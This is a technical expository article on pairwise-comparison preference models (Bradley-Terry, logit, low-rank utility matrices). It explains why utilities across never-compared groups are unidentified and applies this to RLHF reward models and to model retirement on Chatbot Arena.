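# Learning preference models from pairwise comparisons when some items are never compared

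## The preference model and the comparisons it learns from

A preference model is a statistical model of how people choose between items, which can be anything people compare, such as cars, films or chatbot answers. It assigns each item a number, called its utility, that measures how much a person values the item, and it uses the utilities to predict which of two items the person will pick. Fitting the model means estimating these utilities, which cannot be observed directly, by finding the values that best account for many observed choices.

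Some pairs of items are never compared. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (Negahban, Oh and colleagues, 2017) motivates its analysis of grouped comparisons with the example of a shop that sells both cars and phones. A customer compares cars with cars and phones with phones, but never a car with a phone. The paper points out that asking her to compare a car with a phone makes little sense, yet her taste in cars may still help to predict her taste in phones. Ranking phones against cars is a separate problem. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strongly people prefer one answer to another, warns that comparing utilities across domains has no grounding when the training comparisons never cross between them.

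### From utilities to choices

Write $\theta_a$ for the utility of item $a$ to some person. The model gives the probability that she picks $a$ over $b$ as

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{\theta_a}}{e^{\theta_a}+e^{\theta_b}} = \sigma(\theta_a-\theta_b), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and dividing the numerator and denominator of the first form by $e^{\theta_a}$ gives the second. The probability depends only on the gap between the two utilities. It is 0.5 when the gap is 0, $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.731$ when the gap is 1, and 0.881 when the gap is 2. Each further unit multiplies the odds by $e \approx 2.72$, so the probability approaches 1 without reaching it. This scale is called the logit scale.

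Gaps add up, so the model can predict some comparisons that were never made. Suppose a person picks car A over car B with probability 0.731, and car B over car C with the same probability. Both gaps are 1, so the gap between A and C is 2, and the model predicts that she picks A over C with probability 0.881, even if nobody offered her that pair. Most missing comparisons do little harm because a chain of other comparisons can replace them, but no chain connects a car to a phone.

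The same formula extends to choices among more than two items. In the multinomial logit (MNL) model, the chance of choosing an item is proportional to the exponential of its utility. For three cars with utilities 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which gives choice probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The first car is 2.72 times as likely to be chosen as the second, whether or not the third is available. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. It has a well-known weakness, the red bus–blue bus problem, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) mention in their survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. If a commuter is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus, and the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical, the formula gives each option a probability of one third, although the chance of driving should remain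 one half.

### Where the formula comes from

One can derive the logit formula by assuming that a person maximises utility but perceives it with noise. She perceives the utilities of items $a$ and $b$ as $\theta_a + \xi_a$ and $\theta_b + \xi_b$, and chooses the item with the larger perceived utility. The noise terms $\xi_a$ and $\xi_b$ are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell-shaped distribution in which the probability of a value below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$.

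Let $\Delta = \theta_a - \theta_b$. She picks $a$ when $\xi_b \le \xi_a + \Delta$. If $\xi_a$ happens to equal $x$, that has probability $\exp(-e^{-(x+\Delta)})$. Averaging over the possible values of $\xi_a$, with the substitution $t = e^{-x}$, gives

$$P(a \succ b) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \exp\!\left(-e^{-(x+\Delta)}\right) e^{-x}\exp\!\left(-e^{-x}\right)dx = \int_0^\infty e^{-t\,(1+e^{-\Delta})}\,dt = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}.$$

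The difference of two independent Gumbel variables with the same scale follows a logistic distribution. In the course note *Derivation of the logit model*, Bierlaire derives the model for many options by also using the fact that the largest of several independent Gumbel variables with a common scale is itself Gumbel. He can therefore treat all of an item's rivals as a single rival, which reduces the problem to two options.

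Bierlaire also includes a scale parameter $\mu$, where a larger $\mu$ means less noise, so the choice probability is $\sigma(\mu\Delta)$. Choices depend on $\mu$ and $\Delta$ only through their product, so nobody can recover the two separately from choices, and the usual convention sets $\mu = 1$. Under this convention, a large utility gap may mean that the person cares a great deal about the difference, or that she cares little about it but chooses very consistently.

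The formula is older than this derivation. Ernst Zermelo used the pairwise version in 1929 to rate players in tournaments, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952. Train (2003), in the textbook chapter *Logit*, credits Duncan Luce with deriving the logit formula in 1959 from axioms about choice probabilities, without assuming any noise. Later work derived it from Gumbel noise, and in 1974 Daniel McFadden proved the converse, that the logit formula requires noise of this form. Assuming a different noise distribution, such as the normal, therefore gives a different model.

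### One person and many people

The Bradley-Terry model is a pairwise model that gives each item one utility, shared by everyone. This works better for chess players, whose strength does not depend on the observer, than for cars, because people want different things from a car.

To allow for this, Negahban and colleagues arrange the utilities in a matrix $\Theta$ with a row for each person and a column for each item. The entry $\Theta_{ij}$ is the utility of item $j$ to person $i$, and the logit formula applies within each row. If all rows are equal, the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

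An unrestricted matrix is close to useless, though. One person's choices would carry no information about anyone else, and with 1,000 people and 500 items there would be 500,000 numbers to estimate. The way out is to assume that a few hidden features of people and items generate the whole matrix:

$$\Theta_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{r} u_{ik}\,v_{jk}.$$

Here $v_{jk}$ is how much item $j$ has of feature $k$, and $u_{ik}$ is how much person $i$ cares about that feature. The features might correspond to price, quality or looks, but nobody has to name them in advance. A matrix of this form has rank at most $r$, and it is called low-rank when $r$ is small. A rank-$r$ matrix for $d_1$ people and $d_2$ items has $r(d_1+d_2) - r^2$ free numbers. With three features, this reduces the 500,000 numbers to 4,491.

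The Bradley-Terry model is the simplest non-trivial case, since a matrix with identical rows has rank 1. If the population consists of $r$ types of people, each type with its own Bradley-Terry utilities, the matrix has rank at most $r$. Low rank lets car choices inform predictions about phones. If a person's sensitivity to price affects both kinds of choice, her car comparisons help estimate her $u_{ik}$ for price, and that same $u_{ik}$ helps predict which of several phones she will pick.

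Whether real preferences have low rank is an empirical question. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) defends the assumption by citing earlier findings that a few latent factors often govern how people's preferences vary. The results of Negahban and colleagues also cover matrices that are only approximately low rank, though the error then falls more slowly.

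### What maximum likelihood does

The data are a list of $n$ comparisons. In comparison $t$, person $i_t$ sees items $a_t$ and $b_t$; set $y_t = 1$ if she picks $a_t$ and $y_t = 0$ if she picks $b_t$. Write $\Delta_t = \Theta_{i_t a_t} - \Theta_{i_t b_t}$ for her utility gap between the two. The log-likelihood, averaged over comparisons, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[\,y_t\,\Delta_t - \log\!\left(1+e^{\Delta_t}\right)\Big].$$

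Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the choice the person made. For $y_t=1$ the term equals $\log\sigma(\Delta_t)$, and for $y_t=0$ it equals $\log(1-\sigma(\Delta_t))$. Maximum likelihood picks the utilities that maximize the sum, which are the ones that make the observed choices most probable.

With two items, one can maximize the likelihood by hand. Suppose a person compares cars A and B ten times and picks A seven times. Up to the factor $1/n$, the log-likelihood is $7\Delta - 10\log(1+e^\Delta)$. Its slope, $7 - 10\,\sigma(\Delta)$, is zero when $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.7$, so the estimated gap is $\log(7/3) \approx 0.85$ and the model reproduces the observed frequency exactly. With three or more cars, the model usually can't match the frequency for every pair, because the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and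 C. In the Bradley-Terry model, the best fit then satisfies a weaker condition, which is that each car's expected number of wins equals its actual number. The log-likelihood is concave in the utilities, so every local maximum is a global maximum, and gradient ascent finds it if there is one.

The likelihood may have no finite maximum. If A wins all ten comparisons, the likelihood keeps rising as the utility gap grows, so the estimate goes to infinity. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, cite the exact condition, which Lester Ford proved in 1957. When the utilities must sum to zero, a finite and unique maximum exists if and only if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other item. Cars and phones fail this condition however much data the shop collects, because no wins connect them. Adding a constant offset to all the phone utilities therefore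 leaves the likelihood unchanged.

The likelihood also treats the outcomes as independent, and Fang and colleagues note that the usual analysis assumes the selection of pairs is unrelated to the utilities. Shoppers violate the second assumption when they compare only phones they already like. The Bradley-Terry model is restrictive too. With ten items, it has only nine free parameters to fit 45 pairwise probabilities. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of shared utilities can reproduce the pattern, however much data is collected.

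### Reward models

Developers of language models use the same likelihood in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training a model on people's judgements of its output. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between responses and use them to train a reward model, usually a second language model with a small added layer that outputs one number, $r(x,y)$, for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. If the annotator chose $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$, the training loss is $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$, which is the negative of one term of the log-likelihood above. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the original language model so that its responses score higher. Liu, Shi and Sun's survey *Reinforcement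 Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) gives the quantity to maximise in this last step as the average reward minus $\tau$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. Without that penalty, the language model may learn to produce responses that score well because of flaws in the reward model but that nobody likes.

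Liu and colleagues give an example of a comparison from the PRISM dataset. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One language model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the reader should check a recent source, and the annotator prefers that answer. This choice is evidence about the gap between the two answers. In the preference model, an item is a response together with its prompt. *LoRe* (2025), which fits low-rank reward models to individual users, describes the common practice of having annotators rank responses to the same prompt. As with the cars or the phones, responses to one prompt are compared with each other but usually not with responses to other prompts.

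Unlike the classical set-up, a reward model has no separate free parameter for each item. A single network computes all the scores, so it can score responses it has never seen. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that, for this reason, the classical theory does not carry over directly. The theory applies more directly to public chatbot rankings, which also use people's judgements between two responses to one prompt. There the items are the chatbots, and the same chatbots are compared on many prompts, which links the comparisons.

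### A running example

One small case will serve throughout. A person has the following utilities for three cars and three phones:

| Item | Utility |
|---|---|
| Car A | 2 |
| Car B | 1 |
| Car C | 0 |
| Phone X | 5 |
| Phone Y | 4 |
| Phone Z | 3 |

She can compare any two of the three cars, or any two of the three phones, any number of times. This gives three pairs of cars and three pairs of phones. She never compares any of the nine pairs made up of a car and a phone.

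## Finding the separate groups and centring utilities within them

The six items in the running example form two groups, which is clear from the items' names. In a data set with thousands of items, the groups may be much harder to spot, so it helps to build the comparison graph, which has a node for every item and an edge between any two items that people compare. Two items belong to the same group if a path of edges connects them. These groups are the graph's connected components.

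One way to find the groups is to start with each item in its own group, go through the comparisons one by one, and merge two groups whenever a comparison involves an item from each. In the running example, comparing Car A with Car B causes a merge, and so does comparing Car B with Car C. Comparing Car A with Car C then changes nothing, because they are already in the same group. The phones also need two merges, so four merges turn the six starting groups into two. The procedure takes one pass through the data and does not depend on which item won each comparison.

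### Counting what the data identify

Every merge lowers the number of groups by one, so going from $d$ separate items to $G$ groups takes $d-G$ merges. A comparison causes a merge exactly when earlier comparisons do not already imply the utility gap between its two items. For each person, the data therefore identify $d-G$ independent contrasts, meaning differences between utilities. The remaining $G$ numbers are the offsets, one constant for each group, and more data on the same pairs cannot reveal them.

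In the running example, $d=6$ and $G=2$, which leaves four contrasts and two offsets. The person can compare six pairs, two more than the minimum needed to estimate the contrasts. The extra pairs make the estimates more precise and provide a check on the model, because the largest of the three gaps in each group should equal the sum of the other two.

The probabilities for all nine pairs of a car and a phone depend on a single missing number, the difference between the phone offset and the car offset. With $G$ groups, $G-1$ independent differences are missing. The remaining offset doesn't need to be known, because adding the same constant to every item's utility changes no comparison.

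With $d_1$ people and $d_2$ items, there are $d_1(d_2-G)$ contrasts and $d_1G$ offsets. Offsets make up a larger share of these numbers when the groups are smaller. If a shop sells 500 items in two categories, the offsets are 2 of the 500 numbers that describe each customer. If annotators compare two responses to each of 10,000 prompts and never compare across prompts, there are 20,000 items in 10,000 groups, and half of the numbers are offsets.

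In the Bradley-Terry model, a single graph is enough even if different people supply different edges, because everyone shares the same utilities. If utilities differ between people, one person's comparison of A with B and another's comparison of B with C do not link A to C for either of them. Each person's own comparisons must then link the items, unless a further assumption, such as low rank, relates different people's utilities. Negahban and colleagues assume that people and pairs of items are sampled independently, so with enough data everyone compares every pair in the graph, and a single graph is again enough.

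### Missing pairs inside a group

If two items in the same group are never compared, their utility gap can in principle still be found by adding the gaps along a chain of comparisons that links them. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (Pananjady, Mao and colleagues, 2017) states the general result for models in which the probability depends on a difference of utilities. If the graph is connected and each edge has unlimited data, maximum likelihood recovers every utility gap, and therefore every probability. With limited data, longer chains give noisier estimates.

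Predicting a missing comparison in a connected graph relies heavily on the form of the model. Pananjady and colleagues contrast the logit model with a family of models that assume only that the items have an order and that a wider separation in the order never makes the better item less likely to win. In the simplest of these models, the better item wins with the same probability whichever two items meet. Suppose that A beats each of B and C with probability 0.75, and that B and C are never compared. The logit model gives B and C equal utilities and predicts an even contest. In the simplest model, B beats C with probability either 0.75 or 0.25, and the comparisons with A don't determine which, even though they connect the graph. Pananjady and colleagues prove that this happens on many connected graphs, in particular on those with a large set of items that nobody compares with one another.

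The logit model fills in missing pairs by assumption, and we can test that assumption on pairs that have direct comparisons. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) did this in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people see answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. For each pair of chatbots with at least three shared opponents, they computed the log-odds from the direct votes, leaving out ties. They then computed the log-odds implied by votes against the shared opponents, and fitted a line relating the two. If the logit model is right, the slope should be 1.

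For unrelated chatbots the slope was 0.99. It was 1.10 for different generations from the same laboratory, 1.23 for different sizes of one generation and 1.28 for different versions of one model. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other chatbots implied 60.3%. Bakshi and colleagues explain the higher slopes by the old idea that people compare near-copies on the few details that differ, which makes the votes more one-sided. A chain therefore worked well between dissimilar chatbots but understated the gap between similar ones. Whether the same happens with reward models is an open question, because Arena scores a chatbot across many prompts and a reward model scores one response to one prompt.

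### Groups that arise by chance

Groups can also arise by accident, among items that people could easily compare, when comparisons are few. Suppose there are $n$ items, and each pair independently receives a comparison with probability $p$. A given item has no comparisons at all with probability $(1-p)^{n-1}$, so the expected number of isolated items is

$$n(1-p)^{n-1} \approx n\,e^{-pn}.$$

Setting $p = c\,\log(n)/n$, with the natural logarithm, turns this into $n^{1-c}$, so the expected number of isolated items grows with $n$ if $c<1$ and shrinks towards zero if $c>1$. With 1,000 items, it is about 32 at $c=0.5$ and about 0.03 at $c=1.5$.

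When pairs are chosen at random, isolated items are the main obstacle to connecting the graph, and the whole graph becomes connected at about the point where none remain. Han, Xu and Chen (2020), in *A General Pairwise Comparison Model for Extremely Sparse Networks*, cite the standard result that if each pair of $n$ items is compared with probability $p$, the graph is disconnected with high probability whenever $p$ is below $(1-\varepsilon)\log(n)/n$, for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$. For 1,000 items the threshold is about 0.0069, or roughly 3,450 of the 499,500 possible pairs, which gives each item about seven opponents. Deliberately chosen pairs could link all the items with 999 comparisons, so random choice takes about three and a half times as many.

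A connected graph is necessary for estimating all the utilities together, but it does not guarantee accurate estimates. Han and colleagues prove that when the utilities stay within a fixed range, the largest error in the maximum likelihood estimates goes to zero if $p$ is at least of order $(\log n)^3/n$. This exceeds the connectivity threshold by a factor of order $(\log n)^2$.

The threshold is also a reason to run the group search on the comparisons people made, and not only on the pairs the design allowed. In a small sample, a category that should be one group may split into several. More comparisons from the same design will eventually join these fragments, but they will never join the cars to the phones, because the design gives every car-phone pair a probability of zero.

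### The graph Laplacian

The same information about groups is also available from a matrix called the graph Laplacian, which appears in most of the theory of learning from comparisons. Let $P_{jk}=P_{kj}$ be half the probability that the next comparison is between items $j$ and $k$, with $P_{jj}=0$, so that all the entries of $P$ add up to 1. Negahban and colleagues define the Laplacian as

$$L = \operatorname{diag}(P\mathbf{1}) - P,$$

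where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones. The diagonal entry for an item is the sum of its row of $P$, and the other entries are the negatives of those in $P$. If the person in the running example is equally likely to compare any of the six allowed pairs, each pair has probability 1/6 and the matching entries of $P$ are 1/12. The Laplacian is then

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} B & 0\\ 0 & B\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\frac{1}{12}\begin{pmatrix} 2&-1&-1\\-1&2&-1\\-1&-1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

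with one block for the cars and one for the phones.

Multiplying out gives, for any vector $v$ with one entry per item,

$$v^\top L v = \sum_{j<k} P_{jk}\,(v_j-v_k)^2.$$

If $v$ holds a person's utilities, this is half the average squared utility gap in a randomly drawn comparison. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) weights each pair by its observed fraction of the comparisons, which gives the same kind of matrix, twice as large on average.

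The Laplacian sends a vector $v$ to zero exactly when $v$ is constant on each group. If $Lv=0$, then $v^\top Lv=0$. Every term of the sum in the formula is non-negative, so every term must be zero, and $v_j=v_k$ whenever people compare $j$ with $k$. A path of such comparisons connects any two items in a group, so $v$ is constant on each group. Conversely, if $v$ is constant on each group, then every term of $(Lv)_j=\sum_k P_{jk}(v_j-v_k)$ is zero, because either $P_{jk}=0$ or $j$ and $k$ are in the same group and $v_j=v_k$.

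Let $g_k$ be the indicator vector of group $k$, with a 1 for each item in the group and a 0 for every other item. By the argument above, the null space of $L$ consists of all linear combinations of $g_1,\dots,g_G$. It has dimension $G$, so $L$ has rank $d-G$, which is the number of identified contrasts. In the running example, the null space consists of the vectors $(a,a,a,b,b,b)$, and the eigenvalues of $L$ are 0 (twice) and 1/4 (four times).

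The number of zero eigenvalues therefore gives the number of groups, but the merging procedure is a safer way to count them. A very weak link between two parts of a group produces an eigenvalue close to zero, which a computer with limited precision may fail to distinguish from an exact zero. Such a link still identifies the gap between the two parts, though estimating that gap may take many comparisons.

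The Laplacian also describes the shape of the likelihood. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, give the matrix of second derivatives of the log-likelihood. If $V_{jk}$ is the number of comparisons between $j$ and $k$, and $\Delta_{jk}$ is their utility gap, the curvature in direction $v$ is

$$-\sum_{j<k} V_{jk}\,\sigma(\Delta_{jk})\big(1-\sigma(\Delta_{jk})\big)\,(v_j-v_k)^2.$$

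This is again a weighted sum over compared pairs, with positive weights. It is zero when $v$ is constant on each group and negative for every other $v$. The log-likelihood is therefore flat in directions that change only the offsets and curved in every other direction. A small sample may still give infinite estimates, but enough data on the same pairs will make them finite.

### Offsets and the centred matrix

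If two utility matrices differ only in their offsets, they assign the same probability to every comparison people can make. Negahban and colleagues gather all such matrices into an equivalence class,

$$[\Theta] = \Big\{\Theta + \sum_{k=1}^{G} u_k g_k^\top \;:\; u_k\in\mathbb{R}^{d_1}\Big\}.$$

The $i$-th entry of the vector $u_k$ is the offset that person $i$ adds to every item in group $k$. Offsets may differ between people, because one person may love phones while another barely uses them. With unlimited data, we could learn which class the true matrix belongs to, but not which member of that class it is.

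To work with a single matrix, Negahban and colleagues represent each class by the member that satisfies

$$\Theta g_k = 0 \quad\text{for every group } k.$$

The product $\Theta g_k$ contains each person's total utility for the items in group $k$, so the condition requires each person's utilities to sum to zero within each group. Every class has exactly one such member. If group $k$ has $n_k$ items, adding offsets $u_k$ changes the totals from $\Theta g_k$ to $\Theta g_k+n_ku_k$, because the groups do not overlap. The totals become zero exactly when $u_k=-\Theta g_k/n_k$. Centring therefore means subtracting each person's average utility for a group from their utility for each item in it.

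In the running example, the cars have utilities 2, 1 and 0, with average 1, and the phones have utilities 5, 4 and 3, with average 4. After centring, both groups have utilities 1, 0 and −1. The gaps within each group are unchanged, so Car A still beats Car B with probability 0.731 and Car C with probability 0.881, and the same holds for the phones.

Centred utilities give the wrong probabilities for pairs across groups. Phone Z, the worst phone, has a true utility of 3, and Car A, the best car, has a true utility of 2, so she would choose the phone with probability $\sigma(3-2)=0.731$. Their centred utilities are −1 and 1, which would give $\sigma(-1-1)=0.119$. Phone X and Car A both have a centred utility of 1, which would give a probability of 0.5, but she would choose the phone with probability $\sigma(5-2)=0.953$.

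Centring did not estimate these probabilities, because it assigned the value 0 to both the average car and the average phone by definition. Group centring is a convention for writing down the identified contrasts, and it carries no information about pairs in different groups. A centred utility of 1 means that an item is one unit better than the average of its own group.

### Other conventions

Another common convention sets the utility of one reference item to zero. If there are several groups, each needs its own reference item. The table compares the true utilities, the group-centred utilities, and the utilities under two choices of reference items.

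| | True utilities | Centred in each group | Car A and Phone X set to 0 | Car C and Phone X set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Car B | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Car C | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Phone X | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Phone Y | 4 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Phone Z | 3 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Chance that Car A beats Car B | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Chance that Phone Z beats Car A | 0.731 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.018 |

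Changing the reference car from A to C lowers the apparent chance that the phone wins from 0.119 to 0.018, even though the data are the same. This suggests a quick test for any claim based on fitted utilities. If the claim changes under another valid convention, the comparisons do not support it.

*Least squares for cardinal paired comparisons data* (Singh, Iliopoulos and Davidov, 2024) proves the corresponding facts for a simpler model in which each comparison yields a numerical margin, such as the score difference in a basketball game. A unique least-squares solution exists if and only if the graph is connected. In that case, the estimated gap between any two items is the same under any valid constraint. If the graph is not connected, no estimate exists for the gap between items in different groups.

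Within a single group, the choice of convention affects the error bars. Wu and colleagues prove that, among linear constraints, requiring the utilities to sum to zero gives the smallest total variance of the estimates. They also show with data that a badly chosen reference item, such as one with few comparisons, adds its own uncertainty to the estimates for all the others.

An example with three items, whose pairwise comparisons all carry the same amount of information, $w$, shows why. With centring, each estimate has variance $2/(9w)$, for a total of $2/(3w)$. With a reference item, that item has no variance and the other two have $2/(3w)$ each, so the total doubles to $4/(3w)$. The variance of the gap between any two items is $2/(3w)$ either way, so the data are equally informative. The totals differ because centring measures each utility from the group average instead of from a single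 noisy item.

A third convention is to centre over all items at once, so that the six utilities sum to zero. That is enough for a connected graph, but here it imposes one condition on two offsets. The following utilities satisfy it and fit the comparisons equally well for every value of $t$:

$$\text{cars: } 1+t,\;\; t,\;\; -1+t; \qquad \text{phones: } 1-t,\;\; -t,\;\; -1-t.$$

The true utilities correspond to $t=-1.5$ and the group-centred ones to $t=0$.

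Software may hide this ambiguity. A program that starts with all utilities at zero and follows the gradient of the log-likelihood ends at $t=0$, because each comparison pushes one item up and the other down by the same amount, which keeps the sum within each group at zero. A small penalty on squared utilities has the same effect, because the sum of squares above is $4+6t^2$, which is smallest at $t=0$. Either way, the program would print six utilities on what looks like a common scale, and a reader who did not know about the groups would conclude that the worst phone loses to the best car. Running the group search before the fit avoids this mistake.

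### Centring and low rank

The theory relies on the matrix having low rank, so it matters whether subtracting group averages could raise the rank. Negahban and colleagues remark that it cannot. A slightly stronger statement holds for the matrix's singular values, which measure how much each of its hidden dimensions contributes. The rank is the number of non-zero singular values.

Subtracting the group averages amounts to multiplying by a fixed matrix:

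$$\Theta_c = \Theta\,\Pi, \qquad \Pi = I - \sum_{k=1}^{G}\frac{g_k g_k^\top}{n_k}.$$

The matrix $\Pi$ is symmetric. The groups do not overlap, so $g_k^\top g_l=0$ for $k\neq l$, and $g_k^\top g_k=n_k$. Multiplying out then gives $\Pi^2=\Pi$, so $\Pi$ is an orthogonal projection and never lengthens a vector.

Multiplying by any matrix cannot raise the rank, which settles the claim about rank. For the singular values, take any vector $x$ with one entry per person. Then

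$$x^\top\Theta_c\Theta_c^\top x = \lVert \Pi\,\Theta^\top x\rVert^2 \le \lVert \Theta^\top x\rVert^2 = x^\top\Theta\Theta^\top x.$$

The squared singular values of $\Theta_c$ and $\Theta$ are the eigenvalues of $\Theta_c\Theta_c^\top$ and $\Theta\Theta^\top$. If one symmetric matrix is at most another in this sense, then each of its eigenvalues, in order of size, is at most the matching eigenvalue of the other. Centring therefore does not increase any singular value.

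The bound applies to every member of the equivalence class, because multiplying by $\Pi$ removes the offsets and turns every member into the same $\Theta_c$. The centred matrix therefore has the lowest rank and the smallest singular values in its class. Assuming that the centred matrix has low rank is thus the weakest low-rank assumption the class permits.

Unlike group centring, subtracting a reference item's utility can increase singular values, though it cannot raise the rank either. For one person and one group with utilities 1, 0 and −1, the only singular value is the length of the row, $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. Subtracting the first item's utility gives 0, −1 and −2, with length $\sqrt5\approx2.24$. Group centring has the smaller defect that it can increase the largest absolute entry. For example, utilities of 1, 1 and −1 become 2/3, 2/3 and −4/3.

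Centring can also lower the rank of the utility matrix, and the lost information may be important. Suppose a second person has the same car utilities as the first, 2, 1 and 0, but phone utilities of 0, −1 and −2. She would choose Phone Z over Car A with probability $\sigma(-2-2)=0.018$, against 0.731 for the first person. The two rows are not proportional, so the matrix has rank 2. After centring, both rows are 1, 0, −1, 1, 0, −1, and the rank is 1. The two people differ sharply in how much they care about phones relative to cars, but we can't learn this from comparisons made only within each group.

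Choosing the matrix in a class with the lowest rank, and so the fewest hidden features, does not recover the offsets. In this example, that rule would give both people the same offsets and make them agree about every choice between a car and a phone, which is wrong. It would also leave more than one answer, since any shared pair of offsets keeps the rank at 1. More generally, if $w$ is any vector of item weights, the offsets $u_k=\Theta_c w$ give the matrix $\Theta_c(I+wg_k^\top)$, whose rank is no higher than that of $\Theta_c$. Learning the offsets requires either comparisons between groups or some further assumption about how the groups relate.

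### Retired models on Chatbot Arena

Public leaderboards have a version of this problem because the items they rank change over time. New chatbots enter Chatbot Arena every month and the operators retire old ones, so many pairs are never compared. The leaderboard still puts all the chatbots in one ranking, which makes sense only if the votes link them all, directly or through other chatbots.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of Chatbot Arena, warns that retiring models may break the links. It counts 47 models publicly listed as retired in the site's code and another 205 that the operators silently retired by cutting their sampling rates to almost zero. It reports that retirement affected 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source models, compared with 80% of proprietary ones.

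The evidence that the graph is disconnected is much weaker than these counts might suggest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* argues only that the Arena's comparisons "can potentially" become disconnected, and supports this with a simulation of 2,000 contests between seven imaginary models with known strengths. The fitted ranking matched the true one when every model could be paired with every other, but misplaced four of the seven when the pairings were restricted. The paper calls the restricted graph both "sparse" and "disconnected", but these are different faults. More votes on the same pairs would repair a ranking from a sparse connected graph, but in a disconnected graph they would leave the ranking across groups arbitrary.

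Retiring a model does not remove any edges from the graph as long as the old votes stay in the data. A new chatbot that was never compared with a retired one may still be linked to it through a third chatbot that was compared with both. The graph would split only if a set of new chatbots was never compared with any model connected to the older ones, for example because the operators replaced the whole pool at once. Gradual turnover would be more likely to produce a long chain of comparisons, which keeps the graph connected, though weakly.

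The published votes also suggest a well-linked graph, at least for the earlier period. The log that Bakshi and colleagues analysed covers 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024, and 2,650 pairs in it had at least 50 non-tied votes. Each model therefore had about 41 well-sampled opponents on average. A small isolated group could still exist despite that average, and the log ends before the period in early 2025 when *The Leaderboard Illusion* measured which models were inactive.

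A second simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* has four models and two kinds of task, and the mix of tasks shifts from one kind to the other over time. Model B beats model D 90% of the time on one kind and 20% of the time on the other. Retiring model D halfway through changed the ranking of the models, including those that stayed. Comparing models through a chain of votes works only if each model's utility stays the same, and votes from 2023 may measure something different from votes from 2025. The group search cannot detect this problem, because the graph can still be connected.

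In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena promised to explain more clearly how it retires models and to mark the retired ones explicitly. It also disputed several other claims, such as the size of the advantage developers gain from testing many versions in private. The reply does not address the argument about disconnected comparisons.

LMArena gives reasons in its leaderboard policy for retiring a model, such as the arrival of a newer one in the same series. It also states that the Arena samples some models more often than others and reweights the votes to keep the scores unbiased. Reweighting can correct for pairs that have too few votes relative to others, but it cannot help when two groups have no votes between them, because there is nothing to reweight.

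*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends retiring the weakest 30% of models within each category (proprietary, open-weight and open-source), partly to keep the graph connected. This might help, but it doesn't guarantee a connected graph, because a model's category does not determine which opponents it has met. The operators could instead run the group search on the full vote log before each retirement and each time they drop old votes.

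## Why the size of the utilities must be bounded

Centring removes the offsets but does not limit how large the remaining utilities can be. Most guarantees for estimating them need such a limit. Negahban and colleagues search only among matrices that are centred in every group and have no entry larger in absolute value than some number $\alpha$:

$$\Omega_\alpha=\Big\{\Theta \;:\; \max_{i,j}|\Theta_{ij}|\le\alpha,\;\; \Theta g_k=0 \text{ for every group } k\Big\}.$$

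Bounding the utilities limits how much of the utility matrix's total magnitude can lie in entries the sample misses. It also keeps the likelihood curved enough to distinguish between different utilities and keeps the estimates finite.

### Alpha, dynamic range and spikiness

Papers often use these three terms loosely, although each refers to a different number. For pairwise comparisons, Negahban and colleagues define $\alpha$ as the largest absolute entry of the centred matrix and say it measures both the matrix's "spikiness" and its "dynamic range". For rankings of several items, they use $\alpha$ for the largest difference between two of one person's utilities. From here on, $\alpha$ always means the largest absolute entry of the group-centred matrix.

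The dynamic range, $R$, is the largest difference between any two items' utilities, as Bong and Rinaldo (2021) define it for the Bradley-Terry model in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) uses the same term for the largest ratio between two items' strengths, where an item with utility $\theta$ has strength $e^{\theta}$. That ratio equals $e^R$, so a dynamic range of 5 under the first definition is about 148 under the second.

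Spikiness describes how unevenly a matrix's size is spread over its entries. Negahban and Wainwright (2010), in *Restricted strong convexity and weighted matrix completion*, measure it with a ratio. If the sampling favours no person or item, the ratio is

$$\alpha_{\text{sp}}(\Theta)=\frac{\sqrt{d_1d_2}\;\max_{i,j}|\Theta_{ij}|}{\lVert\Theta\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\Theta\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is the largest entry divided by the root-mean-square entry. It equals 1 when all entries have the same size, and $\sqrt{d_1d_2}$ when only one entry is non-zero. Doubling every utility doubles both $\alpha$ and $R$ but leaves this ratio unchanged.

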